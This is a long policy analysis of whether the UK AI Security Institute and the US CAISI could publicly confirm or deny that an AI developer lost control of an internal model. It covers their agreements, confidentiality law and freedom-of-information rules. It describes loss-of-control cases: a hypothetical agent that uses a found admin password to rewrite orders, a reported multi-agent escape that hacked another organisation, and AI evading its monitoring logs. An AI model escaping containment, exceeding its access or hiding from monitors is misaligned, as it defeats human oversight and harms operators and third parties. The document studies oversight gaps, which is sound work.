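# Can government AI safety institutes confirm or deny that an AI lab lost control of a model?

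## The two institutes and what it takes to verify an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, in which a developer (a company that trains such models, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) voluntarily lets government staff try out a new model before its public release.

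Suppose a rumour spreads that a developer has lost control of a model inside its own systems. The model is internal-only: the company runs it for its own research and doesn't plan to release it. Over a weekend, it reportedly got out of the environment engineers had put it in and used machines that nobody had assigned to it. The company won't comment. A journalist, a legislator or someone who has to settle a forecasting question would want an independent party with technical staff to say whether this happened, and AISI and CAISI are the obvious ones to ask. Whether either could answer depends on what kind of body it is, what it gets to see and what it may say in public.

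### AISI

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The idea came from a meeting he held that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on security risks, including national security risks, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The institute still studies loss of control. Its listed research areas include how to oversee AI systems that may be somewhat misaligned, and how capable such systems are of copying themselves or evading control.

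Until July 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham abolished in his first week as prime minister. Responsibility for the institute then passed to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that a ministerial letter placed it more specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI is now very close to the prime minister, but it is less clear who would sign off a sensitive statement. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, could not tell how much of the new arrangement the minister nominally in charge of AI policy would oversee from day to day.

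AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI has no regulatory power, so developers can refuse its requests for documents or interviews. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the end of November, is consistent with this. In it, Burnham asks the companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

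Even the testing depends on access that others can withhold. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models, and that AISI had resumed its tests by October 2026.

### CAISI

The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration set it up after issuing a 2023 executive order on AI and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The safety institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

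The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By autumn 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has also adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Below, CAISI refers to this body under any of its names.

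CAISI is small, with roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold's August 2026 CNN report, *'It feels like early COVID'*. The money is also less secure than the total suggests, because Congress appropriated only $10 million of the year's funding and the rest is a share of a $10 million loan spread over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By Transformer's count, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

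CAISI has no more legal power than its British counterpart, and arguably a weaker position inside its own government. Transformer found that no statute sets out its responsibilities and that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. In April 2026 the White House removed the researcher chosen to lead CAISI, four days into his tenure. The centre is still part of the Commerce Department, but in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information.

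### What counts as losing control

A loss-of-control event is an episode in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they fail, for a time, to prevent or stop it. In an invented example, a shipping company rents a model to work as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, and restricts it to reading the order database. The agent finds an administrator's password in a stray file and starts rewriting orders. Staff notice the next morning and shut it down within a minute. This counts as a loss of control, even though nobody was harmed and the shutdown went smoothly, because the agent exceeded its limits and nobody stopped it until morning.

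An internal event begins inside a developer's own systems, whether or not it reaches outsiders. The best-known example is one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when a system of several agents escaped its environment during testing and hacked into another organisation's system, as Gold recounts. An event like that leaves traces on the victim's machines as well as the developer's, so at least two parties have evidence to show an investigator. In the rumour about the internal-only model, everything happened within the developer's own systems.

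In a near miss, a model tries to cross a limit and the limit holds, so there is no loss of control. For example, an agent in a developer's test environment tries to open a connection to the internet, a firewall refuses it, and an engineer gets an alert. But if the agent kept trying for six hours and only a misconfigured server stopped it, two careful people with the same logs could disagree about whether the operators had "lost control". An institute might therefore know all the facts behind a rumour and still face disagreement about whether they amount to a loss of control.

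### Four conditions for a confirmation

A confirmation, in the sense that matters here, is a public statement by an institute, on its own authority, that a particular event happened. "The company has told us that it had an incident" doesn't qualify, since the authority there is the company's. For a real confirmation, four things have to be true together:

1. The institute learns of the event.
2. It holds evidence that the event happened.
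3. It has permission to speak.
4. It chooses to speak.

The first is harder than it looks. If an event stays inside a developer's systems, the institute will normally hear about it from the developer or from an insider who decides to talk. In March 2026 a parliamentary question asked what mechanisms gave AISI systematic information about incidents with autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. The minister's reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited AISI's close collaboration with developers and mentioned no duty to report incidents. This is indirect evidence, because the question was about infrastructure rather than the developers' own machines, but a formal reporting channel from developers would have been natural to mention. Eight months later, Burnham listed "quick to report incidents" among the things he wanted from developers under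 a future international agreement.

The developer may not know either. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. Similarly, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks complained to Muncaster that reports of breaches by AI agents keep arriving months after the fact. An institute that relies on the developer for news won't hear about incidents the developer misses, and any delay by the developer will delay the institute too.

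An institute can learn of an incident from a phone call with a developer's head of security, but the call provides little evidence that the incident happened. To speak on its own authority, the institute needs material it can examine and, ideally, check against something the developer doesn't control.

An institute can lack permission to speak because of a confidentiality clause, a secrecy law, or an order from higher up in government. In May 2026 the White House had CAISI delete an announcement about new testing agreements, and CAISI then received instructions to stop communicating with the public, according to Gold. An agency under such orders could have complete logs of an incident and still say nothing, so its silence would not show that it knew nothing.

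An institute must also choose whether to disclose what it knows. Developers give the institutes access voluntarily, so an institute that publicises a serious incident may find it harder to get access to the developer's next model. It is hard to know from outside how much this weighs with officials, but the incentive exists. AISI already keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, The New York Times reported. It can be blunt when it or the government wants it to be. At Burnham's request, it published a letter on 30 November 2026 warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", a line quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But that warning was about the technology in general, and naming a company and a date would be a different kind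 of act that would upset different people.

If any of the four conditions fails, the public hears nothing and can't tell which condition failed or whether there was an incident at all.

### Why a denial is harder

A denial is a public statement by an institute that a particular event did not happen. It requires much broader evidence than a confirmation. One good transcript can establish that an agent broke out of its environment, but to establish that no agent did, someone has to look everywhere a breakout could have happened.

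At a large developer, copies of a model may be running in training clusters, in test environments, and on rented machines in another company's data centre. Some may be coding assistants with access to the company's own software, or research agents that start other agents. The search has to cover all of them for the whole period in question. It also has to assume that the logs are complete, but if an AI system evaded its monitoring, its actions might be missing from the logs.

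A rumour is easier to refute when it is specific. If the claim is that a particular model copied itself to a particular cloud provider on the night of 3 October, the traffic records for that night might be enough to refute it. A vague claim such as "They lost control of something this autumn" is close to impossible for an outsider to refute, and even the developer might struggle.

An honest institute will therefore seldom say "it did not happen". It is much more likely to say "we are not aware of it", which describes only what the institute knows. That answer is good evidence that nothing happened if the developer would certainly have told the institute about an incident. If the developer had no reason to tell it, the institute could truthfully give the same answer whether or not an incident occurred. Readers and headline writers easily mistake "we are not aware of it" for a denial, and a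 developer under pressure has a strong incentive to encourage that mistake.

"No comment" commits the institute to even less, since it leaves open both whether the event happened and whether the institute knows anything about it. In the formal version, officials say they can neither confirm nor deny that the requested information exists. This reply protects secrets only if officials also give it when they have nothing to hide, so a single use of it shouldn't change anyone's view much.

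### Model access and records access

Whether an institute can confirm or deny an incident depends on what it can examine, and two kinds of access are easily confused. Model access lets an institute run a model and study its outputs, sometimes with its safeguards removed. Records access lets an institute read a developer's logs, agent transcripts and security alerts, or interview the developer's staff.

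Nearly all the work The New York Times saw or described at AISI relied on access to models. Its testers sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. They also measured how fast models from Anthropic and OpenAI could work through a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which takes a skilled human about 20 hours. These tests establish what a model can do, which helps in judging a rumour. A story about a model breaking out of a well-defended network is more believable if the same model has done so in a test, and less believable if it fails at much easier tasks.

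But showing that a model can do something doesn't show that it has done it. A crash test, similarly, can't be used to find out whether a particular car has crashed. The testers can't find out by asking the model either, because each run starts from the same stored numbers, the model's weights, and these contain no record of what other copies did on the developer's machines. The institute may not even have tested the model in the rumour. The 2024 American agreements provided for access to major new models before and after their public release, but a model used only inside the company has no such release.

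Records could settle the matter, though a developer that chooses which logs to hand over also shapes what they show. Accounts differ somewhat on how much of this material AISI sees. AISI claims that its work with the companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers are not told how the top models are trained and created. Both accounts may be true if AISI learns about methods in general terms but not about particular training runs. The disagreement matters little for the rumour, because knowing how a company builds its models would not give AISI the logs from the weekend in question.

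## What the agreements give the institutes and let them publish

Neither institute has the legal power to demand a developer's logs, so any right to see them would have to come from an agreement with that developer. AISI has announced agreements with four developers and CAISI with five. Most are memoranda of understanding, which state how two parties intend to cooperate and are normally not legally binding.

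The British government has published three of its memoranda in full. No full text of the American agreements is public, and none appears to have been released under freedom of information law, so outsiders know the terms only from press releases and company blog posts.

| Parties | Date | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| UK government and Anthropic | February 2025 | Full text |
| UK government and OpenAI | July 2025 | Full text |
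| UK government and Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Full text, plus the company's account of a research partnership |
| AISI and Microsoft | May 2026 | Announcements by both sides |
| CAISI with OpenAI and with Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Press releases |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Press release, plus Microsoft's account |
| UK and US governments, on their institutes | April 2024 | Official summary |

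If a press release doesn't mention incident reports, the agreement may have no clause on them, or the press office may have left the clause out. A reader with the full text can confirm that the document lacks the clause, but another document could contain it.

### The British memoranda

The earliest agreement is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI was part of at the time. Most of it is about using AI in public services and the wider economy. AISI appears in one bullet point, in which the two sides agree to continue a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum has no terms on access to models, confidentiality, publication or incidents. Its item titled "Situational awareness" is about Anthropic's Economic Index, which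 is data on how people use the company's models at work.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) goes slightly further, saying that the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. AISI could learn of an incident through such a programme, but the memorandum doesn't define the information to be shared or commit either side to setting the programme up.

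AISI gets the most from DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months from December 2025. Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The term "priority" is not defined and could mean priority over other testers or simply early access. The two sides are also to exchange technical information on frontier AI's capabilities and its effects in the world, including "emerging security risks". The only rules on handling information concern data protection and personal data, and there is no clause on commercial secrets, publication or incidents.

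Google DeepMind's description of the deal is broader. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas", along with joint reports and technical discussions. The research topics are how to monitor a model's reasoning, how AI affects people's wellbeing, and what it may do to the economy. They attribute the partnership to a new memorandum "focused on foundational security and safety research". This doesn't fit the published document well, because that also covers the school curriculum and automated laboratories. They may have been describing its security section loosely, or there may be a second, unpublished memorandum.

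No text of the agreement with Microsoft is available. The AI Security Institute announced the partnership in a three-paragraph notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. The partnership covers research on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that its work with the UK and US governments includes testing its frontier models. Neither document mentions confidentiality or incidents.

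All three published memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so AISI could not go to court if Google DeepMind withheld a model. The memoranda also don't stop AISI from talking about an incident. They have no confidentiality clause, and such a clause wouldn't be binding anyway. Any binding duty of silence must come from the law or another agreement. All three are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning they leave any such agreement intact. Lawyers often include this kind of wording as a precaution, so it isn't evidence that a binding agreement exists.

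There are better reasons to think the memoranda aren't the whole arrangement. Isaac and Larter date Google DeepMind's testing partnership with AISI to November 2023, two years before its memorandum. AISI was also testing an Anthropic model in 2024, before any of the three companies' memoranda existed. Somebody must also have settled practical matters, such as who may handle an unreleased model and what happens to the results, but the published texts don't cover them. A minister told Parliament, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that the "full details" of the government's memoranda with the three companies were on GOV.UK. That is fair as a statement about the memoranda, but it doesn't rule out other arrangements.

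The United States temporarily blocked AISI's tests in September 2026. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI would keep its access to models before release, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

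The hold did not breach the two companies' published memoranda, because neither contains a promise of access. Google DeepMind's memorandum does contain one, but Google LLC of Mountain View, California, signed it. Stan quotes the reason for the American demand as "because they're American companies", which would apply to Google too.

### The American agreements

According to NIST, the 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to models before and after release and for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST's announcement didn't mention confidentiality, publication or incidents.

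Those 2024 terms may no longer be current. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The official explanation is that CAISI renegotiated them to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Neither CAISI nor the companies have published what changed, so the new terms could be wider or narrower than the old ones.

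The fullest official account of the current arrangements is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement that the White House then had CAISI delete. It introduced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let the government evaluate models before and after public release. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and many of them give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes from different agencies.

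The agreements also support testing in classified environments. An institute with access to secret material can investigate harder questions, such as those about weapons, but will have more trouble publishing the answers. With several agencies involved, more officials may learn of a problem, but more may also have a view on whether CAISI should mention it.

Microsoft's account of its American agreement mostly concerns testing methods. The company and NIST are to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Microsoft says it will share what it learns as the partnerships progress, but it doesn't say what CAISI may share.

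It isn't clear whether any of these agreements is legally binding. A memorandum of understanding usually isn't, but it can contain binding clauses, often on confidentiality. NIST calls the 2026 documents simply "agreements".

### Whether access reaches internal-only models

Would either institute get to test a model that a developer trained only to help its own engineers write software?

The American agreements of 2024 tied access to a public release, so they probably didn't routinely cover models that a developer used internally and had no plans to release. In its 2026 announcement, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased". CAISI therefore had access to some models that the public couldn't use. But those could include a model due out three weeks after the announcement, or one that the company had tested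 and shelved. NIST didn't say whether any of them was in internal use with no planned release.

Google DeepMind's British memorandum doesn't tie the phrase "frontier models" to release, so on a natural reading it would include a powerful model that only the company's staff use. However, the memorandum lets the company decide which of its models are frontier models and when AISI should have them. AISI also can't ask for a model it doesn't know exists, and outsiders may not hear of an internal-only model until something goes wrong with it.

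The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, suggests that a "more sophisticated approach" than testing around release would be to test throughout a model's life. This would include testing during training, once a model had surpassed the previous state of the art. Such testing would cover many internal-only models, but none of the published memoranda provides for it.

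AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the model the developer will release but are available earlier. This would give the testers more time, but if a rumour arose about the final model, AISI might have tested only a proxy.

### Records and notice of incidents

A working duty to report incidents needs a definition of the events that trigger it, a deadline and someone to receive the report. The public texts and announcements contain none of these. They also don't give either institute a right to read logs or security alerts, or to interview staff about an event.

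Some of the wording could cover a report of lost control, if a developer wanted to make one. An agent that broke out of its test environment would be an "emerging security risk" in the ordinary sense, so Google DeepMind could tell AISI about it under the information exchange in its memorandum. The "data" that Isaac and Larter offer to share could include transcripts of agents misbehaving, particularly as one of the research topics is how to monitor a model's reasoning. But under these terms the developer chooses which transcripts to share, so it could provide some for research and leave out those from a real incident.

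AISI's own list of what it needs for a good evaluation is revealing here. In *Early lessons*, it asks for:

- a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual training to refuse harmful requests
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and to train the model further
- regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during testing
- results from the developer's own evaluations

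The first two items are model access. The other two come closer to records access, because the staff in those discussions may well know if something has gone wrong and might mention it. But AISI wants the discussions so it can get the most out of the model and calibrate its tests. The list is sensible for an institute that set out to measure capabilities, but it leaves out what an accident investigator would ask for, such as logs of what the model has been doing inside the company.

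Nothing in NIST's announcement of the 2026 American agreements requires a company to report an incident. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, to improve products and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. CAISI is to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, research and best practice, so a company might well report an incident to it voluntarily.

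In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, asked Narayan what reporting requirements apply to incidents like OpenAI's escape that July, and whether he thinks they are adequate. Her first question suggests that no published agreement contained a reporting duty, although committee chairs sometimes ask questions when they already know the answer.

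An unpublished agreement may require a developer to tell AISI about incidents. Someone who claims that AISI "would have been told" about an incident is assuming either that such a requirement exists or that the developer would report it voluntarily.

### Who decides what the public sees

AISI's stated aim, which dates from its first months as the AI Safety Institute, is to publish "a select portion" of its evaluation results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It keeps the details of its methods confidential because a developer that knew them could prepare its model for the tests.

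Each of these restrictions could apply to an internal event. The logs belong to the company, so they are proprietary. An account of how a model escaped would probably expose weaknesses in the company's defences, which is sensitive information. If the model used a new hacking technique, there would also be a national security argument for withholding the account. The policy doesn't specify who makes these judgements, or whether a developer's claim that something is proprietary is final. It also covers only the results of AISI evaluations, and a loss-of-control event on a developer's own machines isn't one, so the policy doesn't promise to publish anything about it.

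AISI has been cautious from the start. When it released its first test results in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colours, such as "purple" and "green", so readers could see how each model did but not which company had made it, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported. Inside the institute, staff get information about tests only if they need it, and each main company and each pre-release exercise has its own code name. These precautions make sense for a body that handles valuable trade secrets, but they also mean that many AISI staff may not know what a colleague has learned about a particular developer.

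The government is reluctant to say which models AISI has had access to. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. So the government may not tell an outsider whether AISI ever had access to the model a rumour is about, although the developer can announce that AISI tested it when it chooses.

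None of the public documents grants or rules out a developer's right to see a draft of an institute's public report or to remove material from it. AISI reports its findings to the developer before a model's release, so the company will often see them before the public does. Google DeepMind will presumably have a say over the text of the joint reports it plans to write with AISI, as co-authors normally do. The terms of any developer review of AISI's own reports are unknown.

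The public American documents contain even less about who approves a publication, but one example suggests how it can work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) announced that CAISI, in partnership with AISI, had found security issues in the two companies' systems. The announcement doesn't describe the issues. It directs readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic, which describe the improvements they made as a result. In computer security, it is a common courtesy to let the owner of a flawed system fix the flaw and then explain it. Announcing a loss of control this way would be much less reassuring, because the public would be reading the company's version.

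CAISI has been more forthcoming about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer outside these partnerships. Axios noted that it had published an evaluation of DeepSeek. Anyone can download the company's main models, so CAISI didn't need its cooperation to test them and had no future access to protect. The administration was also keen to beat China and had its own reasons to publicise the results, so the agreements alone can't explain the contrast with OpenAI and Anthropic.

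### What the institutes can tell each other

If one institute learned of an incident but couldn't talk about it, the other might be able to. The two have been partners since 1 April 2024, when their governments agreed a memorandum. The public version is a summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The institutes intend to share information about all their work, within the limits set by national laws, regulations and contracts. They also intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

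The mention of contracts shows that the two governments expected contracts to limit what the institutes could share, though it doesn't reveal what any contract contains. If AISI had signed a contract to keep a developer's information confidential, the partnership wouldn't release it from that contract, and AISI might need the developer's consent before sharing that information with CAISI. The same would apply to CAISI.

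The institutes do share information within those limits. The British AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* includes shared access to models, which goes beyond the summary's commitment to a joint test on a public model. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic said later in 2024 that the British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed the results to the American institute under the memorandum. The American institute had no agreement of its own with Anthropic at the time. An institute can therefore learn things about a developer that it would not have learned through its own agreements.

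The partnership has also continued through changes of government in both countries and changes of name at both institutes. Their joint work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems took place in 2025, and a wider technology deal between the countries, set out in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, includes a commitment to advance the partnership.

The published summary has no rule on whether one institute could speak publicly about what the other had learned. Suppose CAISI told AISI in confidence that an American developer had lost control of a model for two days, while CAISI was under orders to say nothing. AISI doesn't take orders from the White House, but if it made the incident public, CAISI would probably stop confiding in it. Washington can also interrupt AISI's supply of models, as the hold of September 2026 showed. AISI would risk both only if it very much wanted the incident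 known.

It would also have only a colleague's account, because the developer or CAISI would still hold the logs. Even if both institutes announced the same incident, one might have relied on the other's account without examining the evidence itself.

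## Laws and government orders that limit what the institutes can say

Even when an agreement has no confidentiality clause, an institute's staff aren't free to announce what they learn about a developer. British and American law both protect information that companies give the government in confidence, and officials in both countries need permission from their superiors to speak for their agency. During 2026 the White House repeatedly withheld that permission from CAISI.

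### Confidentiality and secrecy in British law

AISI can owe a developer a duty of confidence without signing anything. English courts enforce this duty when someone shares private information and the recipient ought to realise that it is confidential. A call from a developer's security chief about an escaped agent would almost certainly meet that test, and the developer could sue if AISI then announced the incident.

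AISI might win, because courts excuse a breach of confidence when the public interest in disclosure is strong enough. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish internal company documents about faults in a police breathalyser used to convict drivers. AISI could make a similar argument about an agent that was still loose on the internet. The argument would be weaker if staff had shut the agent down after a weekend and nobody was harmed. Government lawyers would have to guess how a judge would rule, and they would probably be cautious.

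Criminal law applies in fewer cases. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants commit an offence if they make certain damaging disclosures about security, defence or international relations without authority. The Act also covers confidential information from another state, so it could apply to something CAISI had told AISI. It wouldn't normally apply to a company's ordinary commercial secrets.

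### Requests under the UK Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public authority for recorded information. The authority normally has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information and, if so, to provide it. Lawyers call the first obligation the duty to confirm or deny. AISI isn't a separate public authority, so its parent department answers requests for AISI's information.

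Most of the Act's exemptions let officials withhold a document if releasing it would cause the harm the exemption covers. They also let officials refuse to confirm or deny that they hold the document if admitting that it exists would cause that harm. The table lists the exemptions that an internal event would be most likely to raise, along with their closest American equivalents.

| Exemption | What officials may withhold | Must they weigh the public interest? |
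|---|---|---|
| UK, section 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | No |
| UK, section 24 | Other information, where national security requires it | Yes |
| UK, section 41 | Information from an outsider, if release would be an actionable breach of confidence | Only indirectly |
| UK, section 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm commercial interests | Yes |
| US, exemption 1 | Properly classified information | No |
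| US, exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside government | No |

Under sections 24 and 43, officials have to release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 has no such test, but officials still have to consider the public interest, because a release isn't an actionable breach of confidence if a court would accept a public-interest defence. Unlike under the other two sections, they start by assuming that they should keep the confidence.

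The public has an obvious interest in knowing whether a developer has lost control of a powerful AI system. The best argument against disclosure is that developers would stop sharing information with AISI. An official could conclude in good faith that a single disclosure would do the public more harm than good.

If AISI asked the National Cyber Security Centre for help with an incident, Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act could let officials withhold the resulting records without weighing the public interest in disclosure. The centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and AISI works with it, as Transformer noted.

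How AISI would use these exemptions is guesswork, because there seems to be no well-known case of a refused request about its dealings with a developer. The closest guide is the minister's refusal to give Parliament a "running commentary" on which models AISI tests. If the government won't confirm routine tests, it is unlikely to confirm that it holds records about a lab losing control of a model.

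### The American rules

Under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), a U.S. federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority loses their job and can face a fine and up to a year in prison. The Act covers more than trade secrets. It also covers information about a company's "processes" and "operations", which could plausibly include an AI agent running on the company's servers outside its control. Prosecutions are very rare, but few officials would want to risk one.

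The Act allows disclosures that are "authorized by law". CAISI has no statute of its own that could authorize them, so its safest course would be to get the developer's consent, and the developer could refuse.

Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act protects much the same information when someone requests it. The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Before then, the government often had to show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. Now it is roughly enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. Agencies also normally warn a company before they release its information, and the company can sue to stop them.

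Americans call a refusal to confirm or deny a "Glomar" reply, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the CIA wouldn't say whether it had any. Courts now accept such a reply if the existence of the records is itself exempt from disclosure. An agency can sometimes keep giving it after the facts are widely known, because courts generally ask whether the agency itself has officially acknowledged them, and a developer's blog post wouldn't count as that acknowledgment.

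Officials could also classify the government's own analysis of how a misbehaving agent broke through a company's defences, if they judged that releasing it would damage national security. A company's email about the agent would not start out classified. Officials are not allowed to classify something just to avoid embarrassment, but it is hard for an outsider to tell when they have.

### One request under both sets of rules

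In a hypothetical example, an agent at a developer called Larkfield escapes its test environment on a Saturday and runs on other machines at the company until Sunday night. On Monday, the company's security chief emails both institutes, and an analyst at each writes a two-page note. A journalist then asks both governments for all records from that month about any Larkfield model acting outside its operators' control.

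In London, the department first checks what it holds. The Act covers only recorded information, so if the security chief had phoned and nobody had taken notes, the department could truthfully reply that it held nothing. In this case it has the email and the note. Officials ask Larkfield for its view, and Larkfield objects. They can withhold the email under section 41. The analyst's own conclusions didn't come from Larkfield, so to withhold those, officials need section 43 and have to weigh the public interest.

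A letter refusing to release "the email" would reveal that the email exists, so the department would probably neither confirm nor deny that it held anything. The journalist could ask for an internal review, complain to the information regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. The regulator and the tribunal can examine the records and order disclosure. This process might well take a year or more.

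In Washington, the request goes to NIST. Exemption 4 covers the email and any part of the note that repeats it, and NIST could try to withhold the rest as internal deliberation under exemption 5. Normally an agency has to say that it found records and is withholding them, which would itself be a hint. To avoid giving that hint, NIST would need a Glomar reply, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist. It would have to argue that the existence of the records was confidential commercial information, which is an unusual argument, or that their existence was classified, which is an argument courts are used to hearing. The journalist could sue, and NIST would have to justify its reply to a judge.

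Even if NIST admitted to withholding twelve pages, the journalist couldn't conclude that an agent had escaped, because the pages might consist of staff asking each other whether the rumour was true.

### The restrictions on CAISI in 2026

According to Gold's sources, the White House had CAISI delete its May announcement because it would conflict with an executive order President Trump planned to sign. CAISI also had to stay out of meetings with other agencies, so for a time it couldn't easily have told the rest of the government about an incident either.

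Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The Journal expected CAISI to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies.

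The administration was worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That was an argument for the pause, because a detailed public review can help an attacker choose a model. Several agencies were also about to take on parts of the same job, so it made some sense to decide who spoke for the government before any of them published more. A White House spokeswoman called the work "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials disagreed and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

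The pause was incomplete or did not last. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a CAISI evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1 May, before the order. On 17 July, CAISI published an evaluation of another Chinese model, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint report on a third Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on 12 August.

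These reports seem to have left things out. In a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish such findings "as appropriate". He also asked why CAISI's model assessments had been blocked.

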